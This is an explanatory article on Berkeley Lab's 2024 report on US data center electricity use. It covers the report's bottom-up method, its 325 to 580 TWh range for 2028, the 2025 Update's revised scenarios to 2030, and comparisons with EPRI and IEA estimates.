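# Berkeley Lab's 2024 Forecast of US Data Center Electricity Demand

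## What is the report, and what did it find?

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), or the 2024 Report for short, is a study of how much electricity US data centers use. A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses many computers for storing, processing and transmitting data. The 2024 Report contains estimates for each year from 2014 to 2023 and a range of scenarios to 2028. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues estimated that US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. For 2028 they gave a range of 325 to 580 TWh, or 6.7% to 12%.

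### Authors, mandate and predecessors

Arman Shehabi, a staff scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), led the research. The other authors worked at or with the lab, which the University of California manages for the US Department of Energy. According to the lab, its Center of Expertise for Energy Efficiency in Data Centers produced the report, and the department's Industrial Efficiency and Decarbonization Office paid for it. Four market research firms supplied input data. Reviewers from about 50 organizations, mainly equipment makers and data center owners, answered questions and commented on drafts. The researchers needed this help because very few companies publish how much electricity their data centers actually use. The report describes this lack of data as a significant limit on its analysis.

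Congress had ordered the study four years earlier, in section 1003 of the Energy Act of 2020. The provision, which now stands in the U.S. Code under *Energy efficiency for data center buildings*, gave the secretary of energy four years from December 27, 2020 to publish an update of a Berkeley Lab study from June 2016. Congress wanted five things in it:

- a comparison of the 2016 estimates and projections with new data for 2015 to 2019
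- an analysis of the impact of information technologies, including cloud computing and virtualization (running several simulated computers on one machine)
- an evaluation of how cloud platforms, mobile devices, social media and big data together affect data center energy use
- an evaluation of water use, with recommendations for reducing it
- new projections, and recommendations for best practices, through fiscal year 2025

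The list does not include AI, but AI hardware became the main source of uncertainty in the report's projections. The report was published on December 19, 2024, eight days before the deadline, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's catalogue entry (2024). Fiscal year 2025 had already begun, so projections that stopped there would have been of little use to anyone planning power plants. The report's projections run to 2028.

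The 2024 Report is the third in a series that began with an earlier act of Congress, which in December 2006 gave the Environmental Protection Agency 180 days to study the growth of data centers. The agency convened a team led by Berkeley Lab researchers. *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) estimated that data centers had used about 61 TWh in 2006, which was 1.5% of US electricity and more than double the amount in 2000. It projected that annual use would reach nearly 100 TWh within five years if trends continued.

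Growth in data center electricity use slowed sharply. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimated that data centers used about 70 TWh in 2014, or 1.8% of the national total, and that this was only about 4% more than in 2010. Use had risen by nearly 90% between 2000 and 2005. Companies were moving their computing from small server rooms to very large facilities, which needed fewer machines for the same work and cooled them more efficiently. The team expected slow growth to continue until 2020, but it sped up before then.

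Shehabi, Jonathan Koomey, Eric Masanet and Dale Sartor co-wrote all three reports. The reports also share a basic method, which is to multiply the number of pieces of equipment by the power each draws and add up the results. The 2024 report argued that three reports in nearly 20 years were too few for such a fast-moving industry, and it called for more frequent ones. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report: 2025 Update* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 months later. It revised the estimates and extended the scenarios to 2030.

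### Terms and units

Federal law defines a data center as any facility that primarily contains electronic equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information, and that uses environmental controls to keep the equipment working. The 2024 Report includes network closets in branch offices, companies' internal computer rooms, and colocation centers, where many customers rent space for their own machines. The largest facilities it includes are "hyperscale" centers, which companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run for services on a massive scale. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites industry analysts who put the power rating of a hyperscale center above 100 megawatts, roughly enough for 80,000 US households. Colocation and hyperscale centers held 20% of the country's servers in 2014 and 74% in 2023. Virginia has the highest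 data center electricity demand of any state, followed by California and Texas.

The main machine in a data center is the server, a computer that does work for other computers over a network. Storage drives and network switches support it. An ordinary server runs on one or more central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose chips that suit most business software. A graphics processing unit (GPU) can carry out many calculations in parallel, as AI models require. GPUs and other chips used for this purpose are called accelerators, and most AI servers contain several of them alongside ordinary CPUs. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs averaged about 7.9 kilowatts in the heaviest AI work the 2024 report analyzed, compared with an assumed 0.6 kilowatts or so for a typical two-CPU server of 2023 at full load.

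AI servers do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model by running large amounts of data through it, and keeps servers busy for long stretches at a fairly predictable load. Inference uses the finished model, for instance to answer a person's question, so its load follows demand from users. Shehabi and colleagues thought inference might eventually use far more energy than training, because developers spread the high cost of training over as many users as they can. They also found inference much harder to model.

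Not all of a data center's electricity reaches the computers. Much of the rest goes to cooling, and some goes to lighting, backup systems and losses in power conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 2, a facility uses as much electricity for everything else as it does for computing. Berkeley Lab estimates that the US average fell from 1.6 in 2014 to 1.4 in 2023, mainly because servers moved to larger, more efficient sites. PUE measures only the building's efficiency, so a facility full of wasteful or idle servers can still have an excellent score.

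Terawatt-hours and gigawatts are often confused. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy, equal to one billion kilowatt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of energy use. One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year, or 8,760 hours, comes to 8.76 TWh, so the 176 TWh that US data centers used in 2023 correspond to an average draw of about 20 GW.

Grid planners usually talk about capacity, which is larger than the average draw because data centers need spare connections and room for peaks. The 2028 range corresponds to an average draw of 37 to 66 GW. Shehabi and colleagues assumed that data centers use half their capacity on average, and so estimated total power demand at 74 to 132 GW. This conversion is rough because, as Smith and colleagues point out, good data on how much of their capacity data centers use are lacking.

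### Electricity use from 2014 to 2028

US data centers used 58 TWh of electricity in 2014, according to *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2024). Consumption stayed at about 60 TWh until 2016 and began to climb in 2017, when the number of servers started to grow and there were first enough GPU servers to affect the total.

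| Year | Electricity use (TWh) | Share of US electricity | Average draw (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 58 | – | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 76 | 1.9% | 8.7 |
| 2023 | 176 | 4.4% | 20 |
| 2028 (scenarios) | 325 to 580 | 6.7% to 12% | 37 to 66 |

The figure for 2014 is lower than the 70 TWh in the 2016 report because the authors had since received slightly lower shipment numbers, concluded that they had overestimated the power of the largest servers, and assumed more efficient buildings. The 2025 Update slightly lowered the most recent historical figures.

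US data center electricity use grew by an average of about 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. The scenarios for 2023 to 2028 give annual growth of 13% to 27%. The report describes consumption as growing at an accelerating rate, which was true through 2023 but will remain true only if growth falls high enough in that range. At the low end, percentage growth would slow after 2023, although data centers would still add about 150 TWh in five years, 50% more than in the previous five.

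The Department of Energy summarized the outlook as a doubling or tripling of data center electricity use by 2028. The report's range for that year is 325 to 580 TWh, or 1.8 to 3.3 times the 2023 level. It gives no central estimate, so neither end of the range nor its midpoint is a prediction on its own. The report's figures for data centers' share of US electricity also depend on a forecast of total national use. Both ends of the range imply a national total of roughly 4,850 TWh in 2028, up from about 4,000 in 2023. If the rest of the economy used less than this total implies, the same data center demand would be a larger share.

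### AI servers and conventional servers

Servers used about 30 TWh in 2014 and nearly 100 TWh in 2023. GPU-equipped AI servers account for the largest part of the increase. They used over 40 TWh in 2023, compared with under 2 TWh six years earlier. Conventional servers' consumption also grew, from about 30 TWh to nearly 60, because companies bought more machines. Annual US server shipments stayed around three million until 2016 and passed 6.5 million in 2022.

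Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory said publicly that data center electricity demand had more than doubled between 2017 and 2023 "largely due to the growth in AI servers". By the report's figures, AI servers contributed somewhat more than half of the growth in server electricity. Conventional computing contributed most of the rest, so the period of flat demand would have ended even without an AI boom.

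The rest of the growth came from equipment around the servers. Storage drives used 7 TWh in 2014 and 16 TWh in 2023. Electricity use by cooling and other building systems more than doubled over the same period, to about 53 TWh, even though their share of all data center electricity fell from 40% to 30%.

AI's share of the 2023 total is less certain than the total itself. Berkeley Lab's estimate of more than 40 TWh for AI servers is nearly a quarter of the 176 TWh total, excluding cooling. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research organization for the power industry, estimated in 2024 that AI used 10% to 20% of data center energy, according to the Congressional Research Service. The institute also estimated that all data centers used 4% of US electricity in 2023, close to Berkeley Lab's 4.4%.

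In the report's scenarios, AI accounts for a much larger share of server electricity after 2023. Servers use about 240 to 380 TWh in 2028, depending on how many GPUs manufacturers ship for AI servers, how hard operators run them, and for how much of the year. Inference used nearly 60% of AI server electricity in 2023, but training uses 50% to 53% in 2028 because the scenarios assign more of the most powerful GPUs to training.

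### Cryptocurrency, water and emissions

The totals exclude cryptocurrency mining, in which specialized machines perform calculations to earn new coins. Mining machines do not appear in the shipment data behind the main estimates, so Shehabi and colleagues covered them in a separate chapter with a different method. They started from the computing rate of the worldwide Bitcoin network, estimated how much electricity it used, and assigned a share to the United States. As a check, they cite the US Energy Information Administration, which identified 137 mining facilities and estimated their use at about 70 TWh for 2023. Including that amount would raise the year's total of 176 TWh by about two fifths, so any comparison with another estimate should account for whether that estimate includes mining.

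The report also estimates data centers' water use and emissions. Data centers consumed about 66 billion liters of water on site in 2023, mostly for cooling, up from 21 billion in 2014. Generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion liters more and caused greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 61 billion kilograms of carbon dioxide. These last two figures are based on the assumption that every data center draws the same mix of power as its local grid. They don't account for companies' renewable energy contracts or on-site generators, which could change the results significantly.

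## How did the authors turn chip shipments into terawatt-hours?

No meter records the combined electricity use of US data centers, so Shehabi and colleagues calculated it, starting from market researchers' counts of servers and chips sold.

### Three ways to estimate the total

Berkeley Lab used a bottom-up method, which counts equipment and multiplies by its power. A top-down estimate starts from totals that governments or companies have measured, and works back from demand for a service to the equipment needed to supply it. One Swedish study combined electricity readings from offices, shops and about 11,000 telecom sites with equipment statistics, then scaled the result up to the world. An extrapolation takes someone else's estimate for a base year and applies a growth rate, or ties electricity use to something like internet traffic.

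Top-down estimates use real meter readings but contain little detail about hardware, so they are a poor guide to how a new kind of chip will change the total. Extrapolation takes little effort and needs little data, but it carries forward any error in the base year, and electricity use no longer tracks data traffic closely. Shehabi and colleagues preferred a bottom-up model because it can follow changes in hardware, though such models need a lot of data and become less reliable when predicting future equipment.

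Berkeley Lab's 2016 report assumed that the power of the largest servers would keep growing by 7% a year, a rate taken from data for 2000 to 2007, which put them at 20 kilowatts by 2020. The 2024 report uses 10 kilowatts for every year, in line with the most powerful servers on sale. The 2016 scenarios also missed the rise of AI.

The authors had stronger doubts about forecasts from electric utilities, which many consultants and banks use as a starting point. They cite research showing that utilities have consistently overestimated both peak and average demand. A utility may also count a data center project before the developer has chosen a site or a power supplier. If several utilities count the same project, their combined forecasts include more data centers than developers will build.

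Their example is Georgia Power, which predicted in 2023 that its summer peak would grow by 7,100 megawatts by 2031. Microsoft (2024), a customer with three data center campuses in the area, objected in a filing to the state's Public Service Commission that the forecast included projects that had not yet chosen Georgia or the utility. Georgia Power had also run 100,000 simulations and planned for the 95th percentile, a demand level that only 5% of the simulations exceeded. Microsoft wanted near-term plans to cover only customers with firm commitments, but it agreed that most of the data center growth was real and that the utility needed more capacity.

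The commission's staff made a similar complaint about the next plan, according to Latitude Media's *In Georgia, stakeholders still can't agree on data center load growth numbers*. Georgia Power assumed that data centers were more likely to go ahead than other large projects. But data centers made up 83% of its pipeline and 83% of the megawatts that had recently dropped out, so the record didn't support this assumption. Removing it would have cut the forecast peak by about 2,000 megawatts. The commission still approved a 10-gigawatt expansion in late 2025, according to Grist's *Utilities in the Southeast may be overestimating the AI boom*.

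Counting shipped servers avoids this problem for past years, because a manufacturer ships each machine only once. For future years, a bottom-up model still depends on a sales forecast, which can also be wrong.

### From shipments to machines in operation

Most of the shipment data came from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm whose server sales data started in 2003 and included forecasts to 2028. A separate IDC dataset listed GPU shipments by brand and model. Omdia, another research firm, supplied the proportions of AI servers with two, four and eight GPUs. The authors used these proportions to estimate the number of servers from the number of GPUs, but assumed that all the most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H100, went into eight-GPU servers. Smith and colleagues point out that the 2024 data covered only GPUs and left out custom AI chips such as Google's.

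The authors then calculated the installed base, which is the number of machines in operation. They took the previous year's base, added new shipments and subtracted the machines that had reached the end of an assumed lifetime. That lifetime is 4.4 years through 2019, 5 years in 2020 and 5.7 years by 2023, based on trends at hyperscale companies and analysts' data. At steady sales of six million servers a year, raising the lifetime from 4.4 to 5.7 years increases the installed base from about 26 million to about 34 million. The authors used the same lifetimes for AI servers and other servers because they had no data to separate the two.

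On these assumptions, the United States had 14 million servers in 2014 and 21 million at the end of 2020, of which 1.6 million were for AI. The total reaches almost 37 million in 2028, including 8 to 12 million AI servers.

### Average power per server

A server's rated power is the maximum on its specification sheet, with every component at full power at the same moment. Engineers need that number to design a building's wiring, but servers rarely if ever reach it. The model needs the average over a year, which it calculates by treating a server as either working or idle:

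average power = (operational power × operational time) + (idle power × idle time)

Operational time and idle time are shares of the year that add up to 1. This split suits AI training fairly well, since a machine is either in a training run or waiting for one. The load on a conventional server varies throughout the day, so the authors used its maximum power as operational power and its average workload as operational time. A server with an average workload of 30% then draws its idle power plus 30% of the difference between its idle and maximum power.

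Berkeley Lab assumed that a typical two-CPU server in 2023 drew at most 600 watts, and 216 watts (36% of the maximum) when idle. At the workloads it assumed for that year, the server averages about 400 watts in a hyperscale center and 280 watts in a company's own computer room, where it does only about a third as much work. The hyperscale server therefore uses less electricity per unit of work, which is much of the reason moving work to large facilities saved electricity in the 2010s.

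The 600 watts is the average from one database, and other sources gave higher figures. Industry analysts suggested 1,000 watts or more, and servers in another database, of benchmark results, averaged about 750. Shehabi and colleagues chose the lower average because servers in the 750-watt database had about three times as many processor cores per chip, and IDC's figures on actual shipments were closer to the lower core count. With the same idle share, using 750 watts would have raised the estimate for each new server by a quarter.

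### What AI servers draw

For AI servers, the authors set operational power at 70% of rated power. Their main evidence was an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, described in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024). The researchers measured the power draw of a server with eight H100 GPUs, rated at 10.2 kilowatts, while it trained an image classifier (ResNet) and a language model (Llama 2, in a version that answered questions about pictures), and then during a stress test that pushed the hardware as hard as possible.

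| Task | Median power (kW) | Share of rated power |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | 18% |
| ResNet, 512 images at a time | 4.68 | 46% |
| ResNet, 4,096 images at a time | 6.26 | 61% |
| Llama 2 | 7.92 | 78% |
| Stress test of GPUs and CPUs | 8.43 | 83% |

The highest reading in any test was 8.48 kilowatts, so rated power overstated even the highest measured draw by a fifth. Power alone is also a poor guide to energy use. In the two ResNet runs, processing more images at a time drew more power but used a quarter as much electricity, because the job took about 5 hours instead of nearly 27.

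Latif and colleagues tested one server with one cooling arrangement. Developers train large models on many servers at once, which sometimes have to wait for data from each other. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) therefore added benchmark data from a cloud company that had trained models on up to 64 such servers. It found that even demanding work drew no more than 76% of rated power on average, and that estimates based on rated power were off by 27% to 37%.

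The 2024 report used an earlier version of this analysis, with nine training runs that averaged between 4.6 and 7.8 kilowatts per server. At 70%, an H100 server draws 7.14 kilowatts, almost the same as the simple average of the five language-model runs. Some of the runs were very short, though, including one that lasted only about two minutes. All nine were training runs on one type of GPU, but the report also applied the 70% to inference, other GPUs and AI servers with no GPUs, on the reasoning that a commercial data center handles a mix of heavy and light work.

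The authors set idle power at 20% of rated power, based on the Brookhaven reading of 18%. They had weaker evidence for operational time, which they assumed to be 80% for training servers and 40% for inference servers. According to Smith and colleagues, these numbers came from conversations with industry experts, with little or no measured data to check them against. The 2025 Update lowers the inference figure.

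For an H100 server, the assumptions give an operational power of 7.14 kilowatts (70% of 10.2) and an idle power of 2.04 kilowatts (20% of 10.2).

- Training: (7.14 × 0.8) + (2.04 × 0.2) = 6.12 kilowatts
- Inference: (7.14 × 0.4) + (2.04 × 0.6) = 4.08 kilowatts

The training server uses about 53.6 megawatt-hours (MWh) over the 8,760 hours of a year, excluding cooling. At its full rated power, it would use 89.4 MWh, or two thirds more.

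The inference server works half as many hours as the training server but uses two thirds as much electricity, because it still draws about 2 kilowatts when idle. Halving its operational time from 40% to 20% would lower its average power by only a quarter. The estimate for inference therefore depends heavily on idle power, which the authors measured on a single machine in a research laboratory.

### Adding the rest of the building

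The model multiplies the number of servers of each type by their average power and by the 8,760 hours in a year. It does much the same for storage and network equipment, using an average wattage per drive and per port or switch. It adds these results to get the electricity use of all computing equipment, then multiplies by PUE to include cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

Shehabi and colleagues had to simulate the national average PUE because so little data had been published. They modeled nine kinds of cooling system, from the simple air conditioners of small server rooms to liquid cooling for AI machines, and matched them with types of data center to make 18 cases. For each case they drew 50 sets of operating conditions, such as indoor temperature and the efficiency of fans and backup power. They then ran every set through a typical year of hourly weather at each of 965 US weather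 stations. They weighted the results by where data centers are and which cooling systems they use. They estimated the mix of cooling systems from manufacturers' sales and expert advice.

The simulations assume that equipment runs as its designers intended, which the authors admit is rarely true. In a badly managed room, for example, one air conditioner may add moisture to the air while another removes it. Real buildings should therefore be less efficient than the simulated ones. But many of the efficiency figures came from studies of older data centers, and the industry has improved since. The authors used the median results for the years through 2023, in effect treating the two errors as roughly equal. They also adjusted the simulations to agree with values companies had reported, so the results are not independent of industry data.

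Any error in PUE affects the whole total. Computing equipment used about 126 TWh in 2023, so an average PUE of 1.5 instead of 1.4 would have added nearly 13 TWh.

### How the range for 2028 was built

For the years after 2023, the authors varied five inputs and calculated a low and a high result.

| Input | Through 2023 | 2028, low | 2028, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU shipments | IDC estimates | IDC's 2023 forecast | IDC's 2024 forecast |
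| Operational power of AI servers (share of rated) | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Operational time, training | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Operational time, inference | 40% | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| National average PUE | 1.4 in 2023 | 1.15 | 1.35 |

Both GPU forecasts come from IDC, one from August 2023 and the other from November 2024. IDC raised its numbers sharply in the second forecast, after AI activity surged in the second half of 2024. The low case assumes that the surge does not last and that shipments return to the growth IDC expected in 2023. Omdia's growth forecast fell between the two. Other forecasts the authors consulted were closer to the low one, but they were older.

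The high case has about 50% more AI servers than the low case, and each one uses more electricity. An H100 server in training averages 7.2 kilowatts in the high case and 5.1 in the low case, mostly because of the higher operational power. The authors kept the total number of servers the same, so conventional servers replace the missing AI servers in the low case, which narrows the gap a little. The PUE values vary by about 10% either way to allow for different cooling systems and ways of running them.

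The published totals are easy to approximate. Servers use 240 TWh in the low case and 380 TWh in the high case. Storage uses about 22 TWh and networks about 23 TWh.

- Low: (240 + 22 + 23) × 1.15 ≈ 328 TWh
- High: (380 + 22 + 23) × 1.35 ≈ 574 TWh

These are within 2% of the report's 325 and 580 TWh. If PUE were fixed at 1.25 in both cases, the two would differ by 175 TWh instead of 246, so servers account for about 70% of the gap and building efficiency for the rest.

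Each bound combines all the extremes that push the total in the same direction. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this hid the effect of each assumption. They also assign no probabilities to the bounds, so the range is not a confidence interval. If the inputs vary independently, results near either end are unlikely, because all the inputs would have to be near their extremes at once. But the inputs may be related. Strong demand for AI could raise both GPU sales and the hours they run, while companies that bought too many GPUs would leave some of them idle.

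Forecasting as far ahead as 2028 adds to the uncertainty. In the slides *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*, Shehabi (2025) said that forecasts three or four years ahead can draw on chip orders and buildings under construction, and that anything longer is "anyone's guess". But Smith and colleagues say chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead. If so, the GPU numbers for 2027 and 2028 were largely analysts' projections.

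The true figure could also fall outside the range, because the authors varied only some of their assumptions. Both cases use the same server lifetimes, idle power for AI servers and forecast of total server sales, and neither includes custom AI chips.

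## How have the numbers held up?

Berkeley Lab's 2007 projection was too high, and its 2016 projection was too low. In 2007 the lab projected that data center electricity use would nearly double from 61 TWh by 2011 if trends continued, but it later estimated that actual use was no more than about 70 TWh.

### The 2016 projection

The main scenario in the 2016 report, "Current Trends", projected constant electricity use through 2020. Other scenarios assumed faster gains in efficiency and projected a decline. Shehabi and colleagues now estimate that use from 2018 to 2020 was higher than in any of these scenarios, and they attribute the difference to AI. By the lab's own figures, AI was only part of the reason, at least at first, since almost all of the 16.3 million servers operating in 2018 were conventional.

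The 2016 report also started from too high a level. The 2024 Report lowered the estimate for 2014 from 70 TWh to 58, a cut of about a sixth, even though 2014 was already over when the lab first estimated it. Revised server estimates account for roughly a third of the difference. Besides using the lower shipment and power figures, the 2024 Report drew on better floor-space data and concluded that more servers were still in companies' own computer rooms, where they do less work and so draw less power. Most of the rest of the difference comes from the lower PUE in the newer simulations.

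The two errors partly canceled out, so the 2016 report was much further off on growth than on total use. The current estimate for 2018, 76 TWh, is only 9% above the flat level forecast in 2016, but 31% above the revised figure for 2014.

### What changed in the 2025 Update

Smith and colleagues reran the model with shipment data up to the third quarter of 2025. They estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, which is at the low end of the 2024 Report's range for that year. They estimate growth of 14% from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023 instead of the earlier figure of 176. The main reasons for the lower figures are lower counts of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024 and new assumptions about inference servers. Since the old and new figures come from the same model, comparing them tests the inputs but not the method.

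The Reference Case forecasts 464 TWh for 2028, close to the middle of the earlier range of 325 to 580 TWh. Demand would have to grow about 25% a year from 192 TWh in 2024 to reach that level. It grew 14% in 2024, which is much closer to the 13% a year in the 2024 Report's low case than to that rate. Smith and colleagues expect growth to rise to 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would bring the total to about 234 TWh and then 302 TWh.

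The 2028 figure looks like a confirmation of the earlier range, but it results from large changes that offset each other.

| Input | 2024 Report | 2025 Update | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU shipments | IDC forecasts of 2023 and 2024 | Far fewer units | Lower |
| Custom AI chips | Left out | Included | Higher |
| Power of AI chips | Mostly H100 generation and earlier | Newer, more powerful chips | Higher |
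| All servers shipped in 2028 | 7.7 million | 9.1 million | Higher |
| Lifetime of servers with AI chips | 5.7 years | 5 years | Lower |
| Inference utilization | 40% | Reaches 20% by 2030 | Lower |
| Training share | 50–53% of AI server energy in 2028 | About 20% of AI server power in 2030 | Lower |
| National average PUE | 1.15–1.35 in 2028 | 1.36 in 2030 | Higher |

The forecasts of chip numbers changed most. Recent estimates of accelerator shipments for 2030 are up to 50% lower than earlier ones, yet in the second half of 2025 analysts sharply raised their forecasts of revenue from the same chips. They now expect manufacturers to sell fewer units, each more expensive and more powerful. Part of the drop may also come from a change in how IDC counts. Its analysts told the lab that they essentially forecast high-end GPUs as equivalents of one chip, Nvidia's B300, based on the amount of silicon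 in each. This is a reasonable basis for an electricity forecast because silicon supply limits production and power use rises with the amount of silicon in a chip. But it makes the number of GPUs a poor guide to whether expected electricity use has gone up or down.

Custom chips, most of them designed by Google and Meta, made up 27% of the roughly seven million accelerators shipped in 2024. IDC estimates only worldwide shipments of these chips and uses the same totals for the United States. The Reference Case therefore includes all of them in the US total, although Google rents out time on its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. This raises the US total by an unknown amount.

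Server counts are not comparable between the two reports. The 2024 Report assumed eight of the most advanced GPUs per server, while the 2025 Update assumes a gradual move to racks built from four-GPU units and counts each unit as a server. This change partly explains why the 2025 Update projects 19 million AI servers in 2030, while the 2024 Report projected 8 to 12 million for 2028.

The shift from training to inference lowers the total because training servers are busier than inference servers. Smith and colleagues took the new split from Omdia, which put training at about 35% of AI server power in 2024. The old and new shares in the table measure different things. If training accounts for 20% of AI servers' power capacity and runs at 80% utilization, it still uses about a third of their energy.

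The PUE figures are harder to explain. Smith and colleagues say they kept the earlier cooling assumptions, but their national average for 2030, 1.36, is above the 2024 Report's entire range for 2028. They also estimate a PUE of about 1.14 for facilities serving AI equipment, and AI servers use about three quarters of all computing electricity in the 2030 Reference Case. To produce the national average, other facilities would need a PUE of about 2, far worse than the 2014 average of 1.6. If they averaged 1.5 instead, the 2030 total would be about 585 TWh rather than 649. The numbers could still be consistent if many AI servers are in ordinary, less efficient buildings.

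Computing equipment alone would use about 320 to 340 TWh in 2028 under the Reference Case, depending on PUE that year. The 2024 Report projected 285 to 425 TWh. The new forecast is therefore slightly below the middle of the old range for computing equipment, but its higher PUE puts it above the middle for total electricity use.

### Scenarios for 2030

In the Reference Case, electricity demand reaches 649 TWh in 2030, more than three times the 2024 level. Four other scenarios each change one part of the Reference Case. The upper bound combines all the changes that raise demand, and the lower bound combines all those that reduce it.

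| Scenario | What changes | 2030 use (TWh) | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference Case | – | 649 | 11.8% |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and custom chips | 578 | 10.5% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom chips | 664 | 12.1% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | AI chips last 4 years, not 5 | 590 | 10.7% |
| High Inference Energy | Higher idle power and inference utilization | 782 | 14.2% |
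| Low bound | All low values together | 521 | 9.5% |
| High bound | All high values together | 843 | 15.3% |

The Consolidated Deployment scenario allows for further cuts to the chip forecasts and for chips that end up abroad. The second is a stronger reason to expect lower US electricity use, since fewer but denser chips may not use less electricity. The High ASIC scenario assumes a number of custom chips closer to Omdia's forecast, which is well above IDC's but may include chips unrelated to AI.

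In the lifetime scenario, shorter chip lifetimes reduce total electricity use because the model keeps sales the same, so fewer machines are running at any time. Smith and colleagues cite reports of some GPUs failing after one to three years, but also clear evidence of AI servers lasting more than five. If companies bought replacements for failed chips on top of their planned purchases, shorter lifetimes would not reduce electricity use in this way.

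The bounds also vary training utilization from 75% to 85%, and the upper bound extends chip lifetime to 5.5 years. Unlike those in the 2024 Report, they do not vary PUE or the power of a busy AI server. Smith and colleagues say they now have reliable data on both and no reason to vary either. The range of 521 to 843 TWh therefore omits two uncertainties that the earlier range included. One is PUE, and the value used is hard to reconcile with the AI facilities' own figure.

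The percentages depend on a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. If NERC counts data centers as Berkeley Lab does, its forecast implies that all other electricity use will grow by 926 TWh, or 24%, between 2024 and 2030, and that data centers will account for a third of total growth.

### Why experts disagree about inference

The High Inference Energy scenario changes the total most, adding 133 TWh with the same number of servers. It assumes that AI servers draw 30% of their rated power when idle, up from 20%, and that inference servers have a utilization of 30% in 2030, also up from 20%.

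The reason is that an inference server in the Reference Case spends most of its time idle. At work it draws 70% of its rated power, and otherwise 20%:

- Reference Case: (70% × 0.2) + (20% × 0.8) = 30% of rated power
- High Inference Energy: (70% × 0.3) + (30% × 0.7) = 42% of rated power

Idle power makes up more than half of the average draw in the Reference Case. Raising idle power alone would bring the average to 38% of rated power, and raising utilization alone would bring it to 35%.

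Berkeley Lab collected opinions on both numbers at an industry workshop in October 2025 and from individual engineers and executives. Several experts said the 2024 Report's 40% utilization was much too high. Companies need enough servers to answer questions during the busiest hours, so many machines have little to do the rest of the time. The experts thought average utilization might be close to that of ordinary servers in companies' own computer rooms, and the Reference Case reflects this advice.

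The new number is no better supported than the old one, because Smith and colleagues still lack data to verify it. Some of the confusion comes from the word "utilization", which in the 2025 Update means a server's average workload as a share of its maximum. Google has claimed "100% utilization" for eight-year-old AI chips, but a cloud company may use the phrase to mean that customers have reserved every chip, and reserved chips can still be idle.

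The experts disagreed more openly about idle power. Some suggested that it could reach 50% of rated power in AI data centers, especially where users expect fast answers, because operators change the factory settings to keep servers ready. A hardware architect at a large chip maker supported the original 20%, which matches the measurement at Brookhaven, but did not confirm that it holds after customers install the machines. Both views could be right, since the architect was describing the product as sold and the others were describing how companies run it.

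Smith and colleagues tested an idle power level of 30%, well below the experts' highest figure. At an idle level of 50%, an inference server in the Reference Case would draw an average of 54% of its rated power instead of 30%. If every AI server idled at 50%, the 2030 total would be roughly 900 TWh, above the upper bound. Measurements from a few large inference sites would narrow the forecast more than another round of expert opinion.

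### Estimates from other organizations

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is a useful comparison because it counts buildings instead of chips. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) estimates that data centers used 177 to 192 TWh in 2024 and projects that they will use 380 to 790 TWh in 2030, or 9% to 17% of US electricity. The low scenario assumes that developers finish most of the projects now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high scenario assumes that they finish all the projects in both groups, plus 30% of those in early planning. These projections are about 60% higher than the ones EPRI published in 2024, mainly because companies have announced and started many more projects.

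EPRI describes its results as broadly consistent with the 2024 Report, but the two agree less closely on current use than that suggests. According to Blanford, Wilson and colleagues in *Powering Intelligence*, EPRI's figures include cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out. If EPRI's 2024 total includes about the 70 TWh that the US Energy Information Administration estimated for mining in 2023, its estimate for all other data centers is only 110 to 120 TWh, far below Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh.

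Percentages can also mislead, because forecasts assume different totals for US electricity use. EPRI's high scenario implies roughly 4,650 TWh in 2030, while the NERC forecast behind the 2025 Update implies about 5,500. Using EPRI's total would raise the share for Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh from 11.8% to about 14%.

EPRI's method depends on how many planned projects developers complete. An analysis by the research firm Sightline Climate, cited in *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026), found that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 might open late or never, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. The 2025 Update does not model limits on grid power, so such delays could leave actual use below its forecast even if the chip numbers are right.

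The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, uses a method much like Berkeley Lab's but expects far less growth. In its 2025 report *Energy demand from AI*, the IEA projects that US data center electricity use will rise by about 240 TWh, or 130%, between 2024 and 2030, which implies an increase from about 185 TWh to 425 TWh. It starts close to Berkeley Lab's figure but ends more than 200 TWh lower in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different forecasts of chip and server shipments, and theirs are newer.

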